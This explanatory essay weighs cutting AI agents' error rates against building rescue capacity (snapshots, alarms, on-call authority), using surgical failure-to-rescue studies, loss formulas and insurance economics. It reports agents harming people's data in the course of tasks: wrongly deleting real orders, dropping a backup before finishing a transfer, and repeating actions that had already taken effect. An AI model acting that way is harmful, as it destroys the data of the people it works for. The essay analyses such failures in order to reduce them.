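# Rescue capacity versus error rate as the target of AI safety engineering

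## The question and its arithmetic

Safety engineers can reduce the harm a system does by lowering its error rate or by building rescue capacity. Rescue capacity consists of the people, tools, saved states and authority needed to catch a failure and reverse it before it does lasting harm. Most organisations do some of both, but money and attention are limited and the two kinds of work have little in common, so AI developers have to decide which should be the main target.

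An AI agent, a language model with tools that let it take actions, might maintain a shop's database. An employee asks it to delete old test records, but its command also deletes several thousand real orders. The shop can make a repeat less likely by using a better model, narrowing the agent's permissions, or requiring a person to approve every deletion. It can also assume that some wrong deletions will still happen and prepare to recover quickly. To do this, it can take a snapshot before every change, set an alarm for drops in the number of orders, and keep an engineer on call who is authorized to restore the table and has practised doing it.

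Models can misjudge which records a command will affect. *MongoBench* (Chen and Qiu, 2026) asked four models to list exactly which records a database query would match, and their accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 92.1%. The damage from such a mistake depends on the database as well as the agent. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) gave small open-weight models hazardous tasks on nine database engines and counted how often protected rows stayed lost after the engine's own undo. This happened in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The gap is partly due to the set-up, because the experimenters had purged the MySQL log that might have been used to rebuild the data on a real server. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice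 of engine in this experiment, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% between models.

### Where the idea comes from

The case for making rescue the target began in surgery. A complication is a harmful event during or after treatment, whether or not anyone made a mistake. In 1992 Silber and colleagues proposed judging hospitals by failure to rescue, the death rate among patients who had a complication. According to *Failure to Rescue* (Tokareva and Romano, 2025), they expected it to track the quality of a hospital more closely than the complication rate does. The 1992 data supported this expectation. *Despite Clues, Failed to Rescue* (Ghaferi, 2017) reports that complications depended mostly on the patients' age and existing illnesses, while failure to rescue depended mostly on the hospital. Later research found hospitals with nearly the same complication rates but very different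 death rates.

The idea draws on older studies of industrial accidents. Tokareva and Romano also credit anaesthetists such as Gaba, who described most anaesthetic accidents as small errors that interact and grow, and noted that staff often have several chances to interrupt the process.

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande presented the idea to a general audience on 3 June 2012, in a commencement address usually cited as "Failure and Rescue". The text is available as Williams College's *Failure to Rescue*, and a version appeared two days later as The New Yorker's *Gawande on failure and rescue* (2012). Gawande had assumed that the least went wrong at the best hospitals, and was surprised by research showing that they "didn't fail less" but "rescued more".

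His main example is Mrs C, an eighty-seven-year-old patient whose operation on a neck artery went well. Two days later she had nausea and a painful belly, which looked like constipation. A young resident suspected something worse. Her surgeon thought he was being alarmist but let him order a scan. It showed that her stomach had twisted and become trapped in her chest, a condition with a textbook fatality rate of 80%. The team had her in surgery within two hours, and she went home within a week.

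Gawande contrasts this with the 2010 explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew saw abnormal pressure in the drill pipe but took two hours to recognise how serious it was. They then sent the flow through equipment that could not handle it, and nobody sounded the general alarm for twelve minutes. Eleven people died. Gawande sorts failures of rescue into wrong plans, inadequate plans and no plan at all, and he finds all three on the rig. He thinks the key error was the delay in accepting that something serious was wrong.

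Two stories in a speech are weak evidence about policy, but they show where a rescue can fail. The medical literature divides rescue into three steps: staff must recognise the problem, report it to someone who can act, and respond in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

### The loss formula

A few terms allow a comparison of the two targets in numbers.

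| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | p | The share of tasks, operations or releases in which something goes wrong |
| Detection | d | The probability that someone notices a failure while it is still reversible |
| Reversal | s | The probability that the response to a failure noticed in time undoes or contains it |
| Rescue rate | r = d × s | The share of failures that people or software catch and reverse before lasting harm |
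| Failure to rescue | 1 − r | The share of failures that nobody rescues |
| Irreversible share | u | The share of failures whose main harm no available action can undo |

A night-shift worker who sees the orders vanish but cannot reach anyone with the right to restore them has achieved detection without reversal.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A rollback, which returns a system to a state or version saved earlier, can meet all three. Where it cannot, compensation may still help, meaning a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the effect without erasing it. A failure is irreversible if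 neither rollback nor compensation deals with the main harm.

Let L be the loss from a failure that nobody rescues. Then:

**expected loss per task = p × (1 − d × s) × L**

Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, the staff rescue half of those failures, and an unrescued failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100 a task. A better model that halves the error rate to 1% cuts the expected loss to $50. A better rescue system that raises the rescue rate from 50% to 75% does the same, because it halves the share of failures that go unrescued.

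Because the formula multiplies p by 1 − r, cutting either by the same percentage has the same value. The better target is therefore whichever one the same resources would cut by a larger percentage. If a month of engineering would remove either 20% of the errors or 30% of the unrescued failures, the month should go to rescue, and so should later months until prevention offers the larger percentage cut. When a budget is split in the best way, the last dollar spent on prevention produces the same percentage reduction as the last dollar spent on rescue.

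Progress in rescue should be measured by the fall in 1 − r, the share of failures left unrescued, because loss is proportional to that share. Doubling the rescue rate from 15% to 30% lowers the unrescued share from 85% to 70% and reduces loss by less than a fifth, while raising the rate from 90% to 95% halves the loss. The rescue rate is the product of the detection and reversal rates, so it cannot exceed the lower of the two. With detection at 62.5% and reversal at 80%, the rescue rate is 50%, and even perfect reversal would raise it only to 62.5%. Reaching 75% with equal rates of detection and reversal would require about 87% for each.

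An error rate of 2% is realistic for a good agent on simple office work. WorkBench is a test of 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with five databases, including a calendar, an inbox and a customer list. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, June 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4's 26% in 2024 is less comparable because it came from an earlier version of the test with faulty answer keys. Real inboxes and calendars are messier than the simulated ones, so error rates in deployment are probably higher.

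Evidence on rescue is much thinner. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of AI agent tools in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 of them and partly in 54, and recovery failed in 45. This gives a rough estimate for s of 15%, or 36% if each partial recovery counts as half a rescue. The true figure may well be higher, since people seldom publicly report a recovery that worked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found many studies of rollback as a mechanism but almost none that measured how well it works.

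So developers have cut p about tenfold on this kind of task, while hardly anyone has measured r. That is a reason to suspect that easy improvements in rescue are still available, but a low rescue rate could also mean that rescue is hard.

### Failures that nobody can undo

The simple formula treats every failure as a candidate for rescue. Now let a share u be irreversible, and let r′ be the rescue rate among the remaining, reversible failures. With separate losses for the two kinds, the formula becomes:

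**expected loss per task = p × [u × L(irreversible) + (1 − u) × (1 − r′) × L(reversible)]**

If u is 20%, then 20 of every 100 failures cannot be rescued. If staff rescue half of the other 80, then 60 go unrescued. A perfect rescue system would cut the unrescued failures threefold, to 20, and no further spending on rescue could lower that number. Prevention has no such limit, provided that it also prevents irreversible failures.

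Irreversible failures also tend to cost more. If each costs 100 times as much as a reversible one, the sixty unrescued failures cost 20 × 100 + 40 × 1 = 2,040 units. Perfect rescue lowers this to 2,000, a cut of about 2%. The shop could get the same result by reducing its error rate from 2% to 1.96%.

The value of rescue therefore depends heavily on u and the relative cost. The next table shows the most that perfect rescue could reduce total loss for a system that already rescues half of its reversible failures.

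| Irreversible share of failures (u) | Same cost as a reversible failure | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98% | 86% | 38% |
| 20% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | 43% | 7% | 0.7% |

These values of u roughly match three published figures, though none of the three measures u exactly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the lowest, reporting that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible in a sample of about a million classified by the company's own model. That is a share of all actions, whereas u is a share of failures. Waghmare and Sufi placed 115 of 536 agent tools, or 21.5%, in their least reversible class; among the 203 tools outside their safest class, the share was 57%. These percentages are based on draft labels for tools, some of which agents may seldom call. The highest figure comes from reports of real damage to files.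 In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, 23% with total loss of the data and 17% with partial loss. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage, so this is probably too high for failures in general. The range is so wide that rescue could account for most of the reduction in harm or almost none of it.

Engineers can change part of u. Deleting a table is irreversible only if nobody kept a copy, so automatic snapshots make some failures reversible. Agents can also undo that protection. In one failure described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an agent dropped a backup before it had finished transferring the data, so the data could not be recovered when the transfer failed. Other failures are irreversible regardless of preparation. For example, a backup can't make a password secret again after a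 stranger has read it.

### Harm that grows before anyone notices

So far a rescued failure has cost nothing. In practice harm accumulates until someone steps in, and restoring the system often leaves that harm in place. If the shop's agent sets a wrong price, an engineer can correct the price in a minute, but customers have already bought at the old one. Write H(t) for the harm done by the time t at which someone detects and stops the failure:

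**expected loss per task = p × [r × H(t) + (1 − r) × L]**

Suppose p stays at 2% and r at 50%, but harm builds up evenly over ten hours to the full loss L. If detection takes five hours, each rescued failure still causes a loss of half of L, and the expected loss is 1.5% of L instead of 1%. Raising the rescue rate to 75% then reduces the expected loss to 1.25% of L, a cut of a sixth rather than the half given by the simple formula. Halving the detection time to two and a half hours has the same effect. Halving the error rate still halves the expected loss, to 0.75% of L, so slow detection shifts the comparison in favour of prevention.

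Delay in noticing a failure matters more when the harm compounds. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also describes an agent that built an early table without filtering out deleted records, which inflated the results of every later analysis because they all reused the table. If compounding harm doubles every hour, then among the failures that staff eventually catch, noticing one hour sooner reduces harm as much as halving the error rate. Cutting the delay from ten hours to five would reduce the harm 32-fold.

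Delay also makes reversal harder. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a snapshot brought back the original text but erased legitimate edits that someone else had made in the meantime. A rollback is likely to destroy more good work the longer a failure goes unnoticed.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied a similar choice for half a century. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished two ways to deal with a risk other than buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, self-insurance lowers its size, and some measures, such as good brakes, do both. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, *Prevention and precaution*, gives locks as an example of self-protection and sprinklers as an example of self-insurance.

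In the standard model a person has wealth w and faces a loss L with probability p. V stands for the value the person puts on the wealth that remains. Someone who spends x on self-protection gets, on average:

p(x) × V(w − L − x) + (1 − p(x)) × V(w − x)

Someone who spends y on self-insurance gets:

p × V(w − L(y) − y) + (1 − p) × V(w − y)

Spending on self-insurance gives up some wealth in the good outcome to improve the bad one, much as an insurance policy does. Spending on self-protection makes the bad outcome less likely, but if it still happens, the person is worse off by the amount spent. This is why, as Courbage and colleagues report, more risk-averse people always buy more self-insurance in the basic model but do not always buy more self-protection.

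Prevention is self-protection. Rescue resembles self-insurance, since a firm pays for it in advance and it limits the damage after something goes wrong. On that reading, a cautious developer has an extra reason to prefer rescue, but the argument assumes that the rescue works. If self-insurance can fail, the worst case is paying for it and still suffering the full loss, so a more cautious person may sensibly buy less of it. This concern applies to a rescue system that works half the time, so a firm has to test its restores before it can rely on the economists' reason for favouring rescue.

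Ehrlich and Becker's best-known result is that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so when insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and more self-insurance, such as sprinklers. Insurance can either reduce or increase self-protection. It makes a loss less painful, which weakens the motive to prevent it, but a premium that falls for careful customers strengthens that motive. In a passage that The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?* quotes, Ehrlich and a later co-author, Yong Yin, say that the outcome depends on whether insurers monitor people's efforts and reward them. If a cloud provider promises to restore any data the shop's agent deletes, the shop will keep fewer snapshots of its own. Whether it also becomes careless about deletions depends on whether the provider charges careless customers more.

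Ehrlich and Becker proved the result only for a loss of one fixed size. *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2026) reaches a sharply different conclusion under other conditions, which include insurance priced well above its expected payouts. The result also doesn't directly cover the choice between prevention and rescue, where no insurer takes part, but the loss formula does. At a rescue rate of 50%, cutting the error rate by one percentage point saves the shop $50 a task; at a rescue rate of 90%, the same cut saves $10. Raising the rescue rate by 25 points saves $50 a task when the error rate is 2% and $5 when it is 0.2%. Prevention and rescue are therefore substitutes for reversible failures, because each makes the other less valuable. Rescue can't help with irreversible failures, so prevention keeps its full value there however good the rescue system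 is.

People who work with agents seem to make this substitution unprompted, checking less in advance and watching and stepping in more. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the change may be people turning off a default setting they found tedious.

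### What the formula takes for granted

Multiplying p by 1 − r assumes that changing one doesn't affect the other. Surgery gives a reason to doubt this. Tokareva and Romano note that some hospitals combine low complication rates with poor rescue, possibly because their staff get less practice. The better the rescue system, the more this matters. A shop with an error rate of 2% and a rescue rate of 90% loses 0.2% of L per task. If it halves its errors but its rescue rate falls to 80% because its engineers are out of practice, it still loses 0.2% of L.

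Prevention can also change the mix of failures. If it halves the error rate by removing only simple, reversible failures, the number of irreversible failures does not change, and u rises from 20% to 40%. The two defences may also share a weakness, as when a monitor built on the same model as the agent misses the same mistakes.

The formula treats a failed rescue as no worse than no rescue. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined what agents did after an action had only partly gone through, mostly in a simulated shopping application. In an estimated 24.6% of confirmed cases, the agent added harm by continuing, most often by repeating an action that had already taken effect. Most of the runs used older or smaller models, so the rate for current models may differ. If a quarter of the shop's failures caused extra damage equal to half of L, its expected loss would rise from 1% to about 1.25%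 of L.

Finally, the formula gives an average, so it treats one loss of $1 million as equal to a hundred losses of $10,000. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb either. But averaging only makes sense if someone is still there to carry out the next task, so the formula is a poor guide for a firm that the single large loss would close, and a worse one for a catastrophe that people would have only one chance to prevent.

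## Hospitals with similar complication rates and different death rates

For more than thirty years, surgical researchers have separately measured the two factors in the loss formula. The complication rate corresponds to p, and the failure-to-rescue rate to 1 − r.

Silber and colleagues reported in 1992 that complications depended mostly on the patients, failure to rescue mostly on the hospital, and the overall death rate on both. They studied 5,972 people who had a planned gall bladder or prostate operation under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. If their findings are right, a hospital that admits frail patients will have many complications even when its staff do everything well, so its complication rate is a poor measure of their work.

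Silber and colleagues later ranked 142 hospitals by deaths, complications and failure to rescue, using records of 74,647 general surgery patients from 1991 and 1992. The rankings by deaths and by failure to rescue were very similar (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical), partly because the same deaths count towards both measures. The rankings by deaths and by complications had a correlation of only 0.21. The correlation between complications and failure to rescue was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, so hospitals with few complications were no better than others at saving the patients who had one.

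### The 2009 comparison

The best-known evidence comes from Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick's *Variation in Hospital Mortality Associated with Inpatient Surgery* (2009). The study used data on 84,730 patients in an American College of Surgeons registry who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered more than 150 hospitals and only operations with a death rate above 1%, and hospitals with high and low mortality performed a similar mix of procedures. The researchers adjusted each hospital's death rate for its patients' risks, sorted the hospitals into five groups by the adjusted rate, and compared complications across the groups.

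| | Lowest-mortality fifth | Highest-mortality fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% | 1.97 |
| Any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% | 0.91 |
| Major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% | 1.12 |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% | 1.71 |

Of every 1,000 patients at the highest-mortality hospitals, 182 had a major complication and about 39 of those died. At the lowest-mortality hospitals, 162 had one and about 20 died. The ratio of the two death counts is 1.92, which is the product of the ratios for complications (1.12) and failure to rescue (1.71). On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, rescue accounts for 82% of the gap. If the highest-mortality hospitals had matched only the complication rate of the lowest-mortality hospitals, their deaths would have fallen from 39 to 35. Matching only the rescue rate would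 have reduced them to 23.

This calculation leaves out deaths without a recorded major complication. The highest-mortality hospitals lost 69 patients per 1,000 in all, about 30 of them without such a complication. At the lowest-mortality hospitals, the figure was about 15. These numbers are rough because the published rates are adjusted, but they suggest that deaths after major complications account for only a little over half of the total gap in death rates. The other deaths may have followed minor complications or unrecorded major ones.

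Ghaferi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Medicare patients who had one of six major operations. Death rates were 3.0% at the best hospitals and 8.0% at the worst. Complication rates were closer, at 32.7% and 36.4%, but failure-to-rescue rates were 6.8% and 16.7%.

### Luck in the rankings

Sorting hospitals by death rate puts some in the high-mortality group only because of bad luck. The 84,730 patients were spread over at least 150 hospitals, or at most about 565 per hospital on average. If every hospital had 565 patients and the same true death rate of 5%, chance would still produce an average of about 6.3% in the fifth with the highest death rates and about 3.7% in the fifth with the lowest.

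Luck of this kind would also look like a difference in rescue. Suppose 17% of patients everywhere have a major complication and 17% of those die, both roughly the averages of the two extreme groups. Then about 85% of the chance variation in deaths after complications comes from how many patients with a complication survive, and 15% from how many patients have one. That is close to the split of 82% to 18% in the real data.

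Statisticians can correct for chance variation in death rates by moving each hospital's rate towards the average, and moving it further for hospitals with fewer patients. In *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer applied this correction to Medicare death rates for three operations. Any ranking that doesn't correct for chance will exaggerate how much hospitals differ in rescue, so studies that model chance explicitly provide stronger evidence.

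### The Swiss study

*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, February 2026) examined 2.4 million surgical patients treated in Switzerland from 2019 to 2023. Of these, 41,506 had at least one of five serious complications, such as pneumonia or sepsis, and 7,310 of those (17.6%) died. The study compared the 61 hospitals that had treated at least 100 patients with these complications. Its model adjusted for age, other illnesses, type of complication and several other factors, and estimated each hospital's effect on the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving).

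The odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. A patient with an 18% chance of dying at an average hospital would have about an 11% chance at the best and a 28% chance at the worst. Yet differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in deaths.

These two results are compatible, since hospitals can account for a small share of the total variance in survival and still differ by an amount that any patient would care about. The 3.1 comes from comparing the most extreme pair among 61 hospitals. The 3.4% reflects the typical difference between hospitals relative to everything else that affects whether a patient lives, most of which has little to do with the hospital. Patients over 85, for example, had about six times the odds of death of those aged 45 or under. Even among patients with identical risks, some die and some survive, and this unpredictability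 also counts in the total variance.

Schwappach and colleagues estimate that 1,045 deaths over the five years were due to hospitals performing worse than average. That is 14.7% of the deaths after these complications, and about 8% of all surgical deaths at the 61 hospitals. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of the 1,045. If the estimate is right, a programme to improve rescue in Switzerland should start by examining those two, and bringing every poor hospital up to average would still leave about 85% of the deaths after complications. Larger gains would require average hospitals to improve as well.

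The researchers say they cannot reliably separate differences in care from unmeasured differences in patients and in how hospitals code their records, so some of the variation between hospitals may not reflect rescue. Hospitals that received many transferred patients had more deaths than the model predicted. Excluding transferred patients lowered hospitals' death rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points but barely changed their ranking. Only 32 of the 61 hospitals kept the same classification (better than expected, worse than expected or as expected) across three versions of the model. The study compares only failure to rescue, so it cannot show whether Swiss hospitals differ more in that than in complications.

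### Other countries and other kinds of surgery

*Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (Peacock, Yanni and colleagues, 2021) covered 6,413 patients in England who had emergency surgery for a hole in the large bowel, which is far more dangerous than planned surgery. Complications occurred in 55.1% of patients, and 24.3% of those with complications died. This rate of death after a complication, called failure to rescue, did not differ between hospitals with low, medium and high mortality. The paper concluded that efforts to reduce deaths should concentrate on avoidable complications.

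That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The hospitals' adjusted death rates varied no more than chance would produce, so there was little difference for either rescue or prevention to explain. With an average of about 34 patients per hospital, the study could have missed all but very large differences. Even if about 24% of patients with complications die at every hospital, a lower rate may still be possible.

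In Japanese trauma care, complication rates also differed between high- and low-mortality hospitals. Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, studied 184,214 injured patients who had survived their first two days in hospital. High-mortality hospitals had more complications than low-mortality ones (14.2% against 11.2%) and higher failure-to-rescue rates (13.6% against 7.4%), although their patients' injuries were slightly less severe. Abe and colleagues contrast this with planned surgery because complications also mattered in trauma care. But the ratio between the two groups, calculated as for the American hospitals, is 1.27 for complications and 1.84 for failure to rescue, so rescue still accounts for more of the difference in mortality.

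The more important difference is in deaths without a recorded complication, which neither ratio covers. They made up more than 60% of deaths in both groups of Japanese hospitals, and 14 of the 25 additional deaths per 1,000 patients at the high-mortality hospitals. Some people simply die of their injuries. Others may have had a complication that staff never recognised, which would be the most complete failure to rescue but would not appear in the rate.

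*Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2014) covered 4.4 million planned surgical admissions to 82 public hospitals in New South Wales, Australia. It ranked hospitals separately on each outcome instead of sorting them only by deaths. Among the largest hospitals, the worst fifth on each outcome had 1.8 times the complication rate and 2.3 times the failure-to-rescue rate of the best fifth. Among the other major hospitals, the next group down in size, the ratios were 5.3 and 2.5, so complications varied more than failure to rescue. Luck and uneven record-keeping inflate these ratios, especially at small hospitals. Still, the ratios show that similar complication rates are partly a product of sorting by deaths. A comparison of high- and low-mortality hospitals can find similar average complication rates in both groups even if the rates vary widely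 within each.

The studies also disagree about whether larger, busier hospitals are better at rescuing patients. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* found that after major liver and bile duct operations, 21.4% of patients with complications died at the busiest hospitals and 29.4% at the least busy, while complication rates hardly differed. In New South Wales, however, the largest hospitals had the highest failure-to-rescue rates, and in Switzerland the risk of death rose with a hospital's volume of surgery. Large hospitals may treat sicker patients than the records show. Schwappach and colleagues also suggest that communication and coordination may suffer in large organisations.

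Changes over time can test the importance of rescue without ranking hospitals. NIHR's *Better care of deteriorating patients has reduced US mortality after surgery*, a summary by Britain's public funder of health research, describes a study of 702,268 Medicare patients who had one of several high-risk operations between 2005 and 2014. Serious complications barely changed, from 14.8% to 14.4%, while failure to rescue fell from 22.9% to 20.3% and deaths within 30 days fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. This national trend is better evidence for rescue than a comparison of hospitals at one point in time.

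The same study compared hospitals by how much they had improved, and attributed 64% of the variation in the change in mortality to failure to rescue and 4–7% to complications. Chance probably affects those figures. The hospitals that improved most had started with a death rate of 9.0%, while those that got worse had started at 6.9%. Some hospitals in the first group probably had a high starting rate by chance, and some in the second a low one.

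### One complication leads to another

Patients seldom die directly of a first complication such as a wound infection. More often, it leads to a second complication and then a third. In *Hospital-level variation in secondary complications after surgery*, Wakeam, Hyder and colleagues (2016) studied 524,860 patients who had planned operations. They counted how often five common first complications were followed by another, and divided the hospitals into fifths by that rate.

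After pneumonia, 58% of patients in the worst fifth of hospitals had a further complication, compared with 23% in the best fifth. After a wound infection, the rates were 59% and 15%. The researchers sorted hospitals by this rate, which guarantees some gap even after adjusting for patients' risks and for luck. But death rates, which they did not use for sorting, also differed. Among patients whose first complication was pneumonia, 10.4% died in the worst fifth and 6.2% in the best. After a heart attack, the figures were 18.3% and 9.7%.

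A simple model shows why stopping the second complication matters so much. Suppose each complication leads to one more with probability q, regardless of how many came before. A patient who has one complication will then have an average of 1/(1 − q), counting the first. That average is 1.3 at q = 23% and 2.4 at q = 58%. Real patients get weaker with each complication, which makes early action more valuable than in the model.

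In such a chain, whether a treatment counts as prevention or rescue depends on which complication you start counting from. Treating pneumonia well rescues the patient from the pneumonia and prevents the kidney failure that might have followed. If a hospital counted every complication separately, better rescue would also lower its complication rate. Likewise, if one bad command damaged several tables and an AI operator counted each table as a separate error, better rescue would lower the operator's error rate.

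### Hospitals that record more appear to rescue better

Failure to rescue is thought to be harder to distort than the complication rate, for reasons given on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. Some hospitals document complications more carefully than others, so rewarding low complication rates may reward poor record-keeping. But once a complication is on record, how staff responded to it should reflect the quality of care.

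But the records also determine who counts as having had a complication. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, 200 patients at each have a complication, and 30 of those 200 die. One hospital records all 200 complications, so its failure-to-rescue rate is 15%. The other misses 80 mild cases and records 120, so its rate is 25%. The care and the deaths are identical, but the hospital with worse records appears to have fewer complications and worse rescue. Multiplying the complication rate by the failure-to-rescue rate gives 3% for both hospitals, because the recording error cancels out.

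This could in principle overturn the 2009 result. If the highest-mortality hospitals had rescued patients as well as the best ones did, they would have had to miss 42% of their major complications. Their true rate would then have been about 31%, almost twice that of the best hospitals, and the deaths would have been a reason to focus on preventing complications. There is no sign that they missed so many, since they recorded slightly more major complications than the best hospitals. They did record fewer complications overall, though, which would be expected if they looked less carefully for minor ones.

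In New South Wales, failure to rescue fell from 15.3% to 12.8% between 2006 and 2009, a drop of 16%. Over the same years, recorded complications, the denominator of that rate, rose from 13.4 to 15.0 per 1,000 admissions, so deaths after a complication fell by only about 6% per admission. If the additional complications were real, rescue improved as much as the 16% drop suggests, but if staff had only become better at recording complications, most of that drop did not reflect better rescue.

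Better monitoring may also help patients directly, which makes the bias hard to remove. Schwappach and colleagues cite an American study in which hospitals that reported following more safety practices detected more complications and had lower failure-to-rescue rates. Staff at those hospitals may have caught problems early enough to treat them or counted more mild cases, and probably did some of both.

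Researchers have partial remedies for unrecorded complications. *Elective cholecystectomy benchmarks*, an October 2026 study of gall bladder surgery, excluded clinics that had reported no complications from its standard for top performance. In 2007, Silber, Romano and colleagues compared three definitions of failure to rescue and found that the original, which counts all deaths, was the most reliable and valid. Counting all deaths prevents a hospital from improving its score by not recording complications that preceded a death.

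No definition of failure to rescue has become standard. Schwappach and colleagues note that published rates range from 1% to more than 40%, depending on the patients and the definition. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2025 review, explains that counting every minor complication dilutes the rate, while counting only those that needed an intervention raises it. Comparing two hospitals that use different definitions may even rank them wrongly. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice*, a review from May 2026, accepted whatever complications each study counted.

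### Explaining a gap and choosing what to fund

Even if rescue explains most of the difference between good and bad hospitals, it might not be the best thing to spend money on. Every hospital sterilises its instruments, so sterilisation explains none of the difference in their death rates, yet few measures save more lives. A new way of preventing infections that no hospital has adopted would also explain none of the difference, but it could be the best use of the money.

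In the 2009 study, the hospitals with the lowest death rates lost 12.5% of patients with major complications using the medicine then available, which suggests that the hospitals losing 21.4% had room to improve. To save as many lives through prevention alone as by matching that 12.5%, the hospitals with the highest death rates would have had to cut major complications from 18.2% to 10.6%, far below the 16.2% in the best group. But because the researchers sorted hospitals by deaths, the 16.2% is weak evidence of how low complication rates can go. The Australian rankings suggest that some hospitals may do much better.

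The comparisons also leave out cost. Earlier American studies, which Schwappach and colleagues cite, linked better survival after complications to larger hospitals and more intensive care capacity. If good rescue depends on intensive care beds, a hospital may find it cheaper to prevent infections, but rescue may cost very little if it depends on junior staff feeling free to call a senior doctor at night. Settling this takes trials in which hospitals change their care and measure the results.

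### From complications to AI failures

Silber's argument for measuring rescue depends on complications coming mostly from the patient. A firm that runs agents on someone else's model is in a similar position. It takes the model's weaknesses as given, much as a hospital takes its patients' illnesses, and has more control over permissions, backups and who is on call. Failure to rescue would be a good measure for comparing such firms. It suits the model's developer less well, because the developer can change the error rate by training a better model.

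Firms have almost the same recording problem as hospitals. A firm with good monitoring will log many small failures that another firm never notices, so it will appear to have both a higher error rate and a higher rescue rate. Harm per task is a safer comparison if someone looks for harm in the same way at both firms. The rescue rate should also count damage that customers discover when no alarm went off, just as the original definition of failure to rescue includes deaths with no recorded complication. Otherwise it will leave out the worst failures of detection.

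Reversal should be easier in software than in medicine, because an engineer with a good snapshot can often restore a database to yesterday's state, which no doctor can do for a patient. Detection may be harder, because an agent can empty a table in seconds, while a complication usually develops over hours or days. A hospital can also expect most complications to arise independently and one at a time, but thousands of firms may use the same model, and a flawed update could cause the same failure at all of them at once. A team that can rescue nine failures in ten on an ordinary day might rescue very few in that situation.

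## Surgical trials of prevention and of rescue

Studies of hospitals that changed their care give better evidence of causation than comparisons between hospitals, especially if the hospitals that changed, or the timing of their changes, were chosen at random. The best-known attempt at prevention is a checklist for the operating room. Two large randomised trials of rescue, one Australian and one Dutch, had very different results.

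### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery, and a group that included Gawande condensed them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the surgical site and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that any necessary antibiotics were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the counts of sponges, needles and instruments are complete.

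Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and rural Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Deaths among patients with complications fell proportionally less, from about 14% to 11%. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for the American hospitals, the drop in complications accounts for roughly 70% of the fall in deaths, as one would expect if the checklist worked by prevention.

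Results from individual hospitals make the cause less clear. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Complications fell most at another hospital, from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of patients there who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so prevention is a plausible explanation. At the first hospital, the new team briefings may have helped, staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study, or the drop may have been luck. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these explanations.

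Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months afterwards at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, and chance alone would produce about five significant results among 101 hospitals.

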